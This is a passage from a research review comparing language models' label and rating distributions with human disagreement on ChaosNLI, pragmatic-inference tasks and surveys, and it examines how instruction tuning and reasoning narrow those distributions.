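The Cuba item described earlier is typical of the MNLI items on which Llama 3.1 405B is marked wrong. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of these errors and found some ambiguity or room for interpretation in every one.

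In another of these items, the speaker thought that working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's. The statement is "I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best." The model chose entailment, as did 66 of 100 people, but the official label is neutral. A strict reader could reject entailment because "best" might cover more than these two campaigns, or because working on a campaign can be better without being more enjoyable.

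People also disagree about some answers that count as right. In one example, the text is "Sorry but that's how it is", and the statement is that this is how things are and there are no apologies about it. The model chose contradiction, which is the official label. Forty people agreed, presumably because "sorry" is an apology, but 48 chose entailment, presumably because they took "sorry but" as a refusal to apologize.

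Different models often give the same unpopular answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to label 1,000 of the MNLI items. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. Of these 51 items, 36 were in the third of the sample that divided people most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the models' "wrong" answer. The models also shared a bias towards contradiction, the label they gave in about half of these errors.

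### Models of 2025 and 2026

The nine models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Each gave one label per item at temperature 0, so Kohli treated the nine votes as a distribution and compared it with the human one. The average total variation distance between the two was 0.19 on the third of the items where people agreed most, 0.26 on the middle third and 0.35 on the third where they agreed least. On an item that people split 55/35/10, a uniform guess would be 0.23 from the human distribution, and the labels of nine random people would be about 0.17 from it. Pooling different models therefore does not reproduce human disagreement, because the models tend to give the same label on items that divide people.

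Li and colleagues did the same with 32 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. Their sample of 1,000 items from each set gives the most recent picture of accuracy on the new majority labels:

| Agreement with the majority label | Abductive NLI | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier of 2020 | 85% | 79% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 86% | 67% | 70% |
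| Average of 32 models (2026) | 91% | 81% | 66% |
| Best of 32 models (2026) | 94% | 85% | 72% |
| Second group of 100 people | 97% | 94% | 86% |

Agreement on the abductive items is now close to the human level, but on MNLI the best model of 2026 is only 8 points ahead of the best classifier of 2020. The wording of the question may explain part of the remaining gap. Kohli asked models for the technical labels without the everyday definitions that the annotators saw, as did Li and colleagues. General ability does not explain the gap well, since xAI's Grok 4.6 had the highest accuracy of the 32 models on the abductive items and the lowest on MNLI.

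On MNLI, the pooled votes of the 32 models had a squared error of 0.197, hardly better than the 0.213 of a uniform guess. They did far better than the guess on the other two sets. The error of a uniform guess can be calculated from the squared errors that Li and colleagues reported for the pooled votes, and equals the average of Σp² − 1/k over the same items, where k is the number of answers.

Averaged over the 32 models in the same figures, the squared error of a single model's label works out at about 0.43 on MNLI, compared with 0.45 for the label of one randomly chosen person. The errors are about 0.27 and 0.34 on SNLI, and 0.13 and 0.17 on the abductive items. One answer from a current model is therefore slightly closer to the crowd than one person's answer, but asking the model again at temperature 0 adds almost no information, whereas asking another person adds some.

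The models seem to have some information about the alternatives that a single label hides. When Li and colleagues changed the order of the label names in the prompt, the models changed 1,524 of their MNLI answers. In 87% of these, they switched to whichever of the two remaining labels more people had chosen. On many items almost nobody chose the third label, so this is a fairly easy test.

The next table lists the scores that have both a uniform baseline and a human bound on the same measure. Lower is better for every score, but squared errors cannot be compared with Jensen-Shannon distances.

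| Model | Method | Measure | Abductive NLI | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform baseline | | Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.321 | 0.383 | 0.302 |
| BERT-base | Trained classifier | Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.321 | 0.235 | 0.306 |
| RoBERTa-large | Trained classifier | Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.213 | 0.221 | 0.311 |
| BART | Trained classifier | Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.222 | 0.220 | 0.317 |
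| Flan-T5-XXL | Sampled answers | Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.159 | 0.270 | 0.271 |
| text-davinci-003 | Token probabilities | Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.373 |
| Stable Vicuna | Token probabilities | Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.310 | 0.390 | 0.303 |
| Estimated human bound | | Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.070 |
| Uniform baseline | | Squared error | 0.334 | 0.327 | 0.213 |
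| 32 models of 2025–2026, pooled | One label from each | Squared error | 0.048 | 0.091 | 0.197 |
| Two groups of 100 people, expected from sampling alone | | Squared error | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

Comparable distances between models' own distributions and people's are available only for models from 2023 or earlier. For the Llama 3.1 generation of 2024, the only evidence is the chart by Madaan and colleagues. Hu and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models as recent as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 for percentages, but their main scores combine ChaosNLI with other datasets. Chen and colleagues tested seven open reasoning models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but for their main results they divided each answer's score by the sum of the scores, so the distances can't be compared with those in the table.

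The published ChaosNLI results for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and the other leading models of 2026 consist of single labels. They show which answer a model prefers, but not whether it would give a 30% probability to an answer that 30% of people chose. Researchers could test this by asking the models for percentages.

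## How closely models match people on implicature, vague clues and everyday likelihood

ChaosNLI annotators chose from two or three answers. In many other experiments on pragmatic inference, people give a number, such as how cold a speaker means by "early winter" or how likely traffic is to get worse after an accident. A model can match the average of these numbers without matching their spread, for example by answering 70 every time when people's guesses average 70 but run from 45 to 95. Researchers have compared averages more often than spreads. In the two largest studies that measured both, the models' answers varied less than people's.

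### How strong is "strong"?

*Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (Lipkin, Wong and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of whole distributions of human and model judgements. Lipkin and colleagues described a tug-of-war game in which players' strength follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. About 30 people read each of 36 sentences, such as "Jack is very strong", and moved a slider to the strength the sentence implied. The model was OpenAI's Codex, which was built to write computer code. Lipkin and colleagues gave it the rules of the game as a program and measured the probability it assigned to translating each sentence into each threshold from 0 to 100, in steps of ten.

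The model's distributions resembled people's for all the descriptions of Jack as strong, including "very strong". They also resembled people's for 17 of 18 sentences that compared Jack with a group, even when the sentence only hinted at the group, as in "someone new to the game". The model did worse with negation and opposites, matching people on only half of the "not weak" sentences and none of the sentences with "weak" or "not strong".

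"Resembled" here means only that the Jensen-Shannon distance was smaller than when the same probabilities were randomly reassigned to the thresholds. This is a weak test, because a smooth peak in roughly the right place would usually pass. For each sentence, Lipkin and colleagues also chose the softmax temperature that best matched people's answers to the other sentences, so the width of the model's distributions came partly from the human data.

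### Placing a clue between two opposites

In the party game Wavelength, one player sees a target on a scale between two opposites and gives a clue, and another player guesses the target. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) turned the game into a test with 100 problems, using 50 pairs of opposites with two targets each. In one problem, the scale ran from hot (0) to cold (100), the target was 70 and the clue was "early winter". Forty people guessed the target, and their guesses averaged 76.3. In another, the scale ran from messy food to clean food, the target was 20 and the clue was "Big Mac". The average guess was 25.2.

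The researchers had six clues for each problem. They kept the one that led 15 people closest to the target, then collected 25 more guesses for it. Because they kept the clearest clues, people probably disagree less on these problems than they would in an ordinary game.

The study tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For open models, the researchers read the token probabilities of the 21 positions from 0 to 100 in steps of five. They instead sampled 32 answers when a model did not provide these probabilities or wrote out its reasoning first.

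Larger models did better, and the best model in each family had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses. That is a strong result, but a high correlation is easier to reach when the targets cover the whole scale, as they do here. With targets spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model with a correlation of 0.9 can still typically miss by about 13 points.

The models generally put most of the probability on a few positions, so their distributions had lower entropy than people's. Writing out the reasoning usually brought them closer to the human distributions. Even with written reasoning and a further method described below, Qwen3 32B, one of the better open models, was still about 12 points from the human distributions in Wasserstein distance. Sampling error probably accounts for part of that distance, but the study does not report the distance between two groups of people for comparison.

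### The Rational Speech Act model

The further method comes from the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012. It treats interpretation as reasoning about why a speaker chose one expression over another, and it has three parts:

L0(s | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) × P(s)

S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L0(s | u) − C(u)])

L1(s | u) ∝ S1(u | s) × P(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world and u is an expression the speaker could use. The literal listener, L0, starts from the prior probability of each state, P(s), and rules out states in which u is false. The term ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is true in state s and 0 if it is false. The speaker, S1, prefers expressions that would lead the literal listener to the right state, with a penalty C(u) for long or awkward ones. A larger α means a stronger preference for the best expression. The pragmatic listener, L1, infers which state probably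 led the speaker to say u.

If "some but not all" and "all" are equally likely beforehand, a literal listener who hears "Some athletes smoke" gives each a probability of 50%, and one who hears "All athletes smoke" is certain of "all". With α at 1 and no utterance costs, a speaker who knows that all athletes smoke says "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third. A speaker who knows that only some do always says "some". A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives "not all" a probability of 1 / (1 + ⅓), or 75%. With α at 4, the probability rises to 94%. The model predicts a graded inference, but 75% is one listener's degree of belief, which may differ from the share of people who would answer "not all".

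*On the Same Wavelength?* used a language model's probabilities for the 21 positions as the literal listener (L0) in an RSA calculation. The model also wrote an alternative clue the speaker might have given for each position, so nobody had to list these by hand. The RSA calculation almost always spread the probabilities more widely. This brought them closer to people's guesses when the model answered directly, but made no further difference when the model had first reasoned in writing. It did not significantly improve the models' accuracy in either case.

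One likely reason is that the models' probabilities were too concentrated for the calculation to change them much. L1 rescales the literal listener's probabilities, so a position with almost no probability usually still has almost none afterwards. The quality of the alternative clues hardly mattered. When Qwen3 32B answered directly, its distance from people was between 13.2 and 13.5 points whether the clues came from Qwen3 32B itself or from a much smaller model.

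RSA helped more when the models gave the clues. A model wrote 32 candidate clues, and RSA favoured those that would lead a model listener to the target. The table shows how far guesses were from the target with clues from Qwen3 32B and with clues from people.

| Who guessed | Model's direct clue | Clue after reasoning | Reasoning and RSA | Human clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.4 | 12.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
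| Llama 3 70B | 15.2 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| People | 15.5 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 9.0 |

Qwen3 32B's RSA clues worked better than human clues when the model was guessing, but human clues worked better when people were guessing. RSA selects clues that Qwen3 32B interprets correctly, and people do not always interpret them the same way. For a target of 60 on a scale from short to long, for example, RSA selected "novella", which people placed at 49 on average. They placed a human clue, "Hollywood movie", at 59 on average.

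### How likely everyday events are

Kamath and colleagues compared whole distributions for much newer models. They built their dataset, ProbCOPA, from 105 questions in an older test in which people choose the more plausible of two effects, and made each effect a separate item. For example, after reading that a drought occurred in a region, some people rated how likely it was that the crops perished, and others rated how likely it was that the water became contaminated. The 328 participants rated up to 30 items each, which gave 25 to 30 ratings for each of the 210 items. The scale had a guide beside it, in which, for example, 50 meant an even chance and 66 to 84 meant "likely".

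The ratings for individual items almost always formed a single peak, and a statistical test detected no significant second peak in any of the 210 items. With about 28 ratings per item, the test could miss a small second group. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, by contrast, found a substantial second peak in 20% of their NLI pairs. People rating ProbCOPA items therefore seem to have understood the sentences in the same way but differed over how likely the event was.

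People agreed most about events they considered very likely or very unlikely, partly because ratings near the end of a scale have less room to vary. They never closely agreed that an event was moderately likely. They also took somewhat longer over items with more varied ratings (a correlation of 0.31), which suggests that the variation was not just due to carelessness.

Kamath and colleagues gave the same guide to eight reasoning models (Gemini 3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.6, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4.1 Fast) and asked each for 30 ratings per item. The models' median ratings were close to people's at both ends of the scale but not in between, because the models seldom gave medium ratings. GPT-5 gave them most often, but it also rarely used the very centre of the scale. A second group of people reproduced the first group's medians along the whole scale.

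The models also varied too little. Gemini 3's ratings were less spread out than people's on every one of the 210 items, and the other models almost never varied more than people did. Kamath and colleagues tried several remedies, most of them on a sample of 30 items:

- **Temperature.** When they raised it, models often began to produce endless random tokens before their ratings varied as much as people's.
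- **Personas.** They told the model to answer as a different person each time, for instance a 58-year-old factory worker in Detroit who is close to retirement. This had little effect on the spread.
- **Reasoning effort.** Switching from low to high effort did not significantly change any model's median rating on any item.
- **Pooling.** Combining the ratings of all the models brought the distribution closer to people's, but it was still farther away than a second group of people.

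Thirty ratings from one model are not quite comparable to one rating from each of 30 people. One person rating the same item 30 times, with no memory of the earlier answers, would probably give less varied ratings than 30 different people. The pooled result is harder to explain by this difference, because the ratings came from eight models by eight developers and still did not match the human distribution.

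The models' written reasoning contained some information about human disagreement that their ratings did not. Gemini 3 wrote longer reasoning for items on which people disagreed more (a correlation of 0.50), but the correlation was weak for some models, such as GLM-4.6 (0.14). Kamath and colleagues found other possible outcomes in 90 of the 100 reasoning samples they read. For example, when asked whether someone with a flat bicycle tyre pumped air into it, Kimi K2 wrote that the person might replace the tube or take the bicycle to a shop.

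In a preliminary test, Claude Opus 4.6's answers varied even less. It typically gave the same number all 30 times, and at low and medium effort it wrote no reasoning. Kamath and colleagues left it out of their main results because they could not tell whether the model or Anthropic's service had classified the questions as not needing reasoning.

### "Some", "warm" and other weak words

People infer "not all" from "some" much more consistently than they infer "not hot" from "warm", although both inferences depend on the speaker having used a weaker word when a stronger one was available. Linguists call such differences scalar diversity. According to *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026), the differences persist even when researchers carefully control the context.

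Scalar diversity causes a problem for tests that count the pragmatic reading as the correct answer. If 90% of people infer "not all" from "some" and 30% infer "not hot" from "warm", a model that always draws both inferences gets full marks but misrepresents most people's reading of "warm". *Continuous Interpretive Steering* similarly argues that methods that push models towards pragmatic readings can remove the differences between words.

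Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words in 100 sentences each. One method was to compare the probabilities the model gave to two continuations, such as "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". The other was to ask the model directly either whether it could conclude one of these sentences or which of the two it could conclude.

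The two methods often disagreed. Across models and prompts, their correlation never exceeded 0.27 and was sometimes negative. Asking directly usually produced more pragmatic readings, especially when the model had to choose between the two sentences. In that condition, Alibaba's Qwen2 models often chose the pragmatic reading nearly every time.

Cho measured scalar diversity by ordering the word pairs and calculating how steeply the share of pragmatic readings fell across them. When the Qwen2 models chose between two sentences, the slope was zero or almost zero in eight of nine combinations of model and prompt. The models had nearly perfect scores and treated "some" and "warm" alike. When asked about one sentence at a time, the same models had slopes between −0.5 and −2.3. Google's Flan-T5 models had clear slopes in most conditions.

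A steep slope shows that a model treats the word pairs differently. Cho did not compare the models' rates with the share of people who draw each inference, so the slopes do not show how closely the models match people. The models were also small and old, the largest being Qwen2 7B from 2024.

*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) gives a small example of the same tendency towards extremes. People gave sentences with "even" an average rating of 2.07 and sentences with "only" 4.31. A language model's averages were 1.41 and 5.00. The model put the two words in the same order as people did, but it gave "only" the highest possible rating every time.

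### Exaggerated and rounded prices

If Bob says a kettle cost $10,000, listeners assume it cost much less and that Bob thought it too expensive. If he says it cost $50, they allow for $49 or $51, but $48 sounds exact. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) compared how three models and people interpreted such statements about kettles, watches and laptops. For each stated price, they asked each model to rate the probability of 20 possible actual prices from 0 to 1, then rescaled the answers to add up to 1.

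To explain exaggeration, Kao and colleagues had extended the RSA model in 2014 with the speaker's feeling, a, and goal, g:

L1(s, a | u) ∝ Σ_g S1(u | s, a, g) × P(s) × P(a | s) × P(g)

A speaker may want to convey the price, the feeling or both. The probability P(s) that a kettle really costs $10,000 is tiny, but a speaker who only wants to express annoyance can name any price that implies it, even an absurd one. The listener sums over the speaker's possible goals and concludes that the price was ordinary or a bit high and that the speaker was annoyed.

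The table shows correlations with people's answers. The last two rows are about background knowledge. The researchers tested this separately by asking how likely someone was to pay each price and how likely a buyer was to find it expensive.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation of the statement | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| The same, after an example of RSA reasoning | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
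| Likely prices | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Which prices seem expensive | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

The models roughly matched people's knowledge of prices but tended to take exaggerated figures literally. People slightly favoured the exact reading for sharp figures such as $48, but the models did the reverse, strongly favouring it for round figures such as $50.

When Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues put the models' own background estimates into the RSA formula, its predictions correlated above 0.9 with people's answers. This suggests that the models had the necessary knowledge but did not apply it. However, Kao and colleagues had developed the formula to explain these same human data, which gave it an advantage. The improvement from the worked example is also weaker evidence for RSA than it seems, because prompts that mentioned only the speaker's goals or only typical prices helped about as much.

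These correlations are based on average judgements, so they do not show whether the models reproduced the differences between people who take a figure literally and people who don't.

### What a question takes for granted

If Paul asks "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?", listeners tend to conclude that Paul believes Julian does. They are less likely to conclude this if Paul asks whether John *thinks* so. Linguists call this projection, because the inference survives even though Paul has only asked a question. Its strength also depends on background knowledge. People draw it more readily if they have read that Julian is Cuban rather than German.

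Pan and Bergen (2025), in *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the materials from an earlier human experiment that combined 20 verbs with 20 statements. The models rated from 0 to 1 how certain the speaker was. All three gave higher ratings when the background made the statement more likely. GPT-4 also reproduced the gradual differences between verbs. The other two did so only when the background was favourable, and otherwise rated most verbs uniformly low.

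For "know" and "think", Pan and Bergen also compared the models with a version of RSA. They used the Akaike information criterion to measure how well each one predicted people's ratings. RSA had the lowest and therefore best score, at 222, followed by GPT-4 at 309, GPT-4o at 342 and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 380. Adding RSA's predictions to those of any language model improved the fit, but adding a language model's predictions to RSA's did not.

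Pan and Bergen suggest that human-like inference may require an explicit representation of what other people believe, which RSA has and language models lack. The evidence for this is limited because researchers had fitted three of RSA's parameters to human ratings from related experiments, whereas the language models received only instructions. RSA's average ratings were also not consistently closer to people's. GPT-4's average rating for "know" matched people's, while RSA's was 0.14 too high. For "think", the language models' average ratings were 0.16 to 0.25 too low and RSA's was 0.22 too high. RSA scored better overall because its ratings rose and fell with people's, and the statistical comparison could correct for ratings that were consistently too high.

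When Pan and Bergen reworded the question to ask whether the speaker *believed* the statement, GPT-4 no longer captured the differences between verbs, but background knowledge affected its ratings in a more humanlike way.

### Working out what a reply means

RSA needs a list of things the speaker could have said or meant, which researchers used to write by hand. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, used language models to generate these lists. In one test, somebody asks Betsy how Alex's performance at a talent show went, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." People chose what she meant from four options, which were that the performance was dull, that Alex sang a song, and two unrelated statements.

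In their system, a language model first checks the reply against Grice's maxims, for instance whether it gives enough information, and the system picks the most plausible violation. The language model then writes four possible interpretations based on that violation and matches each to one of the four options. The system chooses the option with the most matches. The researchers ran it 10 or 20 times per item to estimate a distribution, then calculated how probable people's answers were under that distribution.

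Overall, the system predicted people's answers much better than a single prompt to the same model did, but the benefit came from the weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B. With GPT-4o, the two methods did about equally well. A version that generated interpretations without using the maxims still chose the intended meaning more often than the single prompt did, so listing possible meanings may matter more than checking for violations of the maxims.

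The comparison provides little evidence about individual items. For the researchers' own 120 items, 285 people answered two questions each, an average of fewer than five people per item. The researchers also ran the GPT models at a temperature of 0.1, so repeated answers varied little. A single prompt that nearly always produces the same answer scores very poorly whenever a person chooses a different one.

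Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, on 271 implicatures. They counted how often a model gave the implied statement a higher probability than its negation. For people, they rescaled each person's ratings to average zero, then counted how often the average of about five ratings was above zero.

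| Type of implicature | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" in telephone conversations | 100% | 100% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Newspaper articles | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Constructed dialogues | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 with reasoning) |
| Replies in real telephone conversations | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The perfect score on "some" is weak evidence that the models infer "not all" from it, because Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B also scored 100% when they saw only the "not all" statement, without the sentence that implied it. Statements such as "Not all places nail them for tax" are usually true, so a model can accept them without inferring anything from "some". People might do the same, but the study did not test them this way.

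Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tested whether the models changed their answers when the speaker took back an implicature. For example, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks" implies that Cai needs help, until the speaker adds that someone has probably bought them by now. On 72% of the items from real telephone conversations, people recognized the implicature and then lowered their ratings when the speaker took it back, compared with 40% for the best model.

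GPT-5.4 passed only 32% of the time in these conversations, and also 32% of the time when a follow-up remark supported the implicature. Overconfidence may explain part of the second result, because the researchers estimated GPT-5.4's probabilities from ten answers per item. If the model had already answered "true" all ten times, its estimated probability could not rise.

### Missing comparisons

| Study | Newest models tested | What it compared with people |
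|---|---|---|
| Lipkin and colleagues | Codex | Whole distributions, with a fitted temperature |
| *On the Same Wavelength?* | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Averages and whole distributions |
| Kamath and colleagues | Gemini 3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Medians and whole distributions |
| Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini | Average interpretations |
| Pan and Bergen | GPT-4o | Average ratings |
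| Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke | GPT-4o | Shares of each type of answer |
| Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Accuracy, based on average ratings |

All of these studies used English, and nearly all used short texts that researchers wrote or selected. The researchers asked the models to interpret a sentence or judge a likelihood. None asked a model to estimate how a group of people would answer, although that method worked best in Meister and colleagues' survey experiments.

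The newest models in the main comparisons of whole distributions date from late 2025. None of the studies covers GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 or Kimi K3, which Li and colleagues tested on ChaosNLI. The human answers for ProbCOPA and the Wavelength clues are public, so researchers wouldn't need to recruit anyone to ask newer models to predict the spread of those answers.

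## What instruction tuning and reasoning do to the distribution

Training a model to give the best answer should make its answers less varied than people's, and comparisons of base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model mostly confirm this. This loss of variety appears when researchers read token probabilities or sample answers. When they ask the model for percentages, the instruction-tuned version often matches the spread of human answers better than the base version does. Results on written reasoning conflict more, partly because researchers have measured different things.

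### Why rewarding the best answer narrows the distribution

Reinforcement learning usually combines the reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a single item, training pushes the model towards the distribution q that maximizes

Σ q(a) r(a) − β KL(q‖p₀)

Here r(a) is the reward for answer a, p₀ is the base model's distribution, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

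q(a) = p₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Σ_b p₀(b) exp(r(b)/β)

Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose a base model matches the human split on an item exactly, with 55% entailment, 40% neutral and 5% contradiction, and each label's reward is the share of people who chose it. With β at 0.5, the tuned model gives 64%, 34% and 2%. With β at 0.1, it gives 86%, 14% and less than 0.1%. If the majority label instead has a reward of 1 and the others have none, the model with β at 0.1 puts more than 99.9% on entailment. Training preserves the human split only if all the labels have the same reward.

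Hu and colleagues, who built the SimBench collection of human answers, explain the narrowing by the two directions of KL divergence. Pretraining puts the distribution of human text first in the divergence, which heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something people wrote. Reward training puts the model's distribution first, so a model loses little by ignoring one of several good answers. But the direction matters only when a model cannot match its target exactly. With the three answer letters used for NLI labels, a model can match it, so both directions have the same solution. The narrowing on these labels must therefore come mainly from the rewards, which make the target sharper.

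Developers mostly reward whole responses to ordinary requests, few of which ask for NLI labels, so it takes experiments to tell whether the narrowing carries over to judgements about what a sentence implies.

### Base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model

The effect is easiest to see in choices that have no best answer. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) calculates the exact probabilities that 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models give to 30 numbers. Several base models were close to uniform, including Llama 3.1 8B, whose total variation distance from uniform was 0.107. Instruction tuning concentrated the probability on a few numbers. These numbers differed between models, and the base model's probabilities did not predict them.

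*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests a related task, drawing answers at random from a stated distribution. Instruction-tuned models were further from the target than their base versions by an average of 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.26 for Mistral 7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B. In the OLMo 2 family, the distance grew at every stage of training after pretraining. A model with extra pretraining on code was 0.168 from the target, while its instruction-tuned counterpart was 0.540 away, so more training alone was not the cause.

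Mistral's developers describe its tuning as supervised, without reinforcement learning from human preferences, so reward is not the only possible cause of a narrower distribution. Training a model to imitate one good response per request can also have this effect, much as training on single labels makes a classifier overconfident.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) converted hundreds of psychology experiments into written transcripts, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants, and measured how much probability each model gave to what people actually did. Base models predicted people better than instruction-tuned versions (d = 0.11) and reasoning versions (d = 0.14). Here d is the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, and researchers usually call even 0.2 small. But the direction was consistent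 across the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, and the gap has grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language processing, the areas closest to pragmatic inference. Narrower distributions did not fully explain it, because Binz and colleagues found that tuned models also predicted people's responses less often than base models did. Sharpening the probabilities would have left the most likely answer unchanged, so tuning had also changed which answers the models favoured, and no temperature setting can reverse that.

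The narrowing also depends on context. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that the next-token probabilities of five instruction-tuned models had much lower entropy in the assistant's turns than in the user's. Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat responses and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. Part of that difference is expected, because a model's own responses consist of words to which it assigned high probability. Still, the instruction-tuned model evidently keeps a wide distribution in some contexts, and asking the assistant for an answer may be the worst way to elicit it.

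### Giving answers and describing them

Whether tuning helps or hurts depends on what the researcher asks the model to do. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions on 59 economic opinion questions from a Pew Research Center survey. In one condition, each model answered many times as a survey participant in an interview, and another model assigned the free-text answers to the survey's four options. In the other, each model directly stated the percentage for each option. The table shows the average total variation distance from the survey results. A uniform guess scores 0.271.

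| Model | Sampled answers, base | Sampled answers, tuned | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The tuned models' sampled answers were far worse than a uniform guess, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. Two of the three tuned models were better than their base versions at stating percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version, had the best score, 0.142.

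Although the base models did better in sampling, their answers were hardly closer to the survey than a uniform guess was. The answers did contain some information, since they beat the guess in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance, which gives credit for choosing a neighbouring option, but they beat it in only 11 on total variation.

This difference between sampling and stating explains why studies seem to disagree about which kind of model is more human-like. Binz and colleagues scored the probability that models gave to people's actual responses, and base models did better. On Hu and colleagues' SimBench, where a uniform guess scores 0 and a perfect match 100, instruction-tuned models with more than 10 billion parameters usually did better. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 13 before tuning and 28 after. But Hu and colleagues chose the method that suited each kind of model.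 They took token probabilities from base models and asked instruction-tuned models to state a distribution, so their comparison combines the effect of tuning with the effect of the method.

### Agreement, disagreement and SimBench

The effect of instruction tuning depends on how much people agree, which averages over all questions hide. Hu and colleagues grouped the SimBench questions by the entropy of people's answers, rescaled so that 0 means that everyone agrees and 1 that the answers are evenly spread. For 13 pairs of models, they calculated how much instruction tuning changed the score in each group. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement increased, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss above that. The correlation between entropy and the change in score was −0.942, although group averages produce much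 stronger correlations than individual questions would.

In a statistical analysis, the narrower distributions that tuning produces lowered the score by 1.74 points on average, while the other effects of tuning raised it by 6.46. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain mostly to the models following instructions better.

Base models have an easy advantage on the most divided questions, because a model that spreads its probability evenly, without information about what people would say, is nearly right when their answers are evenly spread. The best base model on SimBench scored only 16, so many of the base models' predictions may have been uninformed in this way. The crossing point is therefore weak evidence that base models have learned more about how people disagree.

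SimBench takes 500 of its questions from ChaosNLI, and most ChaosNLI items probably fall below the crossing point. On the same rescaled measure, the average entropy works out at about 0.50 for the SNLI items and 0.67 for the MNLI items. If the overall pattern holds for ChaosNLI, asking a large instruction-tuned model for percentages should usually work better than reading a base model's token probabilities, except on the most divided items. Hu and colleagues did not publish a separate crossing point for ChaosNLI.

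### Asking reasoning models how people will split

Developers often train reasoning models with verifiable rewards, which are given for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Such problems have one right answer, so this training could make a model worse at recognizing questions with several defensible answers. But writing out its reasoning gives a model room to consider more than one reading.

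Ni and colleagues tested both possibilities with models of five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. They compared DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same base models, and ran the ordinary models with and without written reasoning. In the five datasets, people labelled hate speech, three kinds of emotion in online posts, and which of two chatbot responses was more helpful. People disagree about these subjective labels because of their values and backgrounds as well as the wording, so the results may not carry over to textual inference.

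The models estimated what share of annotators would give a positive label. On items with high disagreement, the reasoning models won 18% of 50 comparisons with ordinary models. Ordinary models did better when they wrote out their reasoning, beating their own direct answers 70% of the time. On a random sample of items, where people agreed more often, the reasoning models did slightly better than ordinary ones on the distance measure, winning 62% of comparisons. Forcing the reasoning models to keep reasoning after they tried to stop produced few significant improvements.

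The comparison is less one-sided by average error than by win rate. With no examples in the prompt, the average error on high-disagreement items was about 26 percentage points for ordinary models answering directly, 21 for ordinary models with written reasoning, and 25 for reasoning models. With five examples, the figures were 24, 24 and 26.

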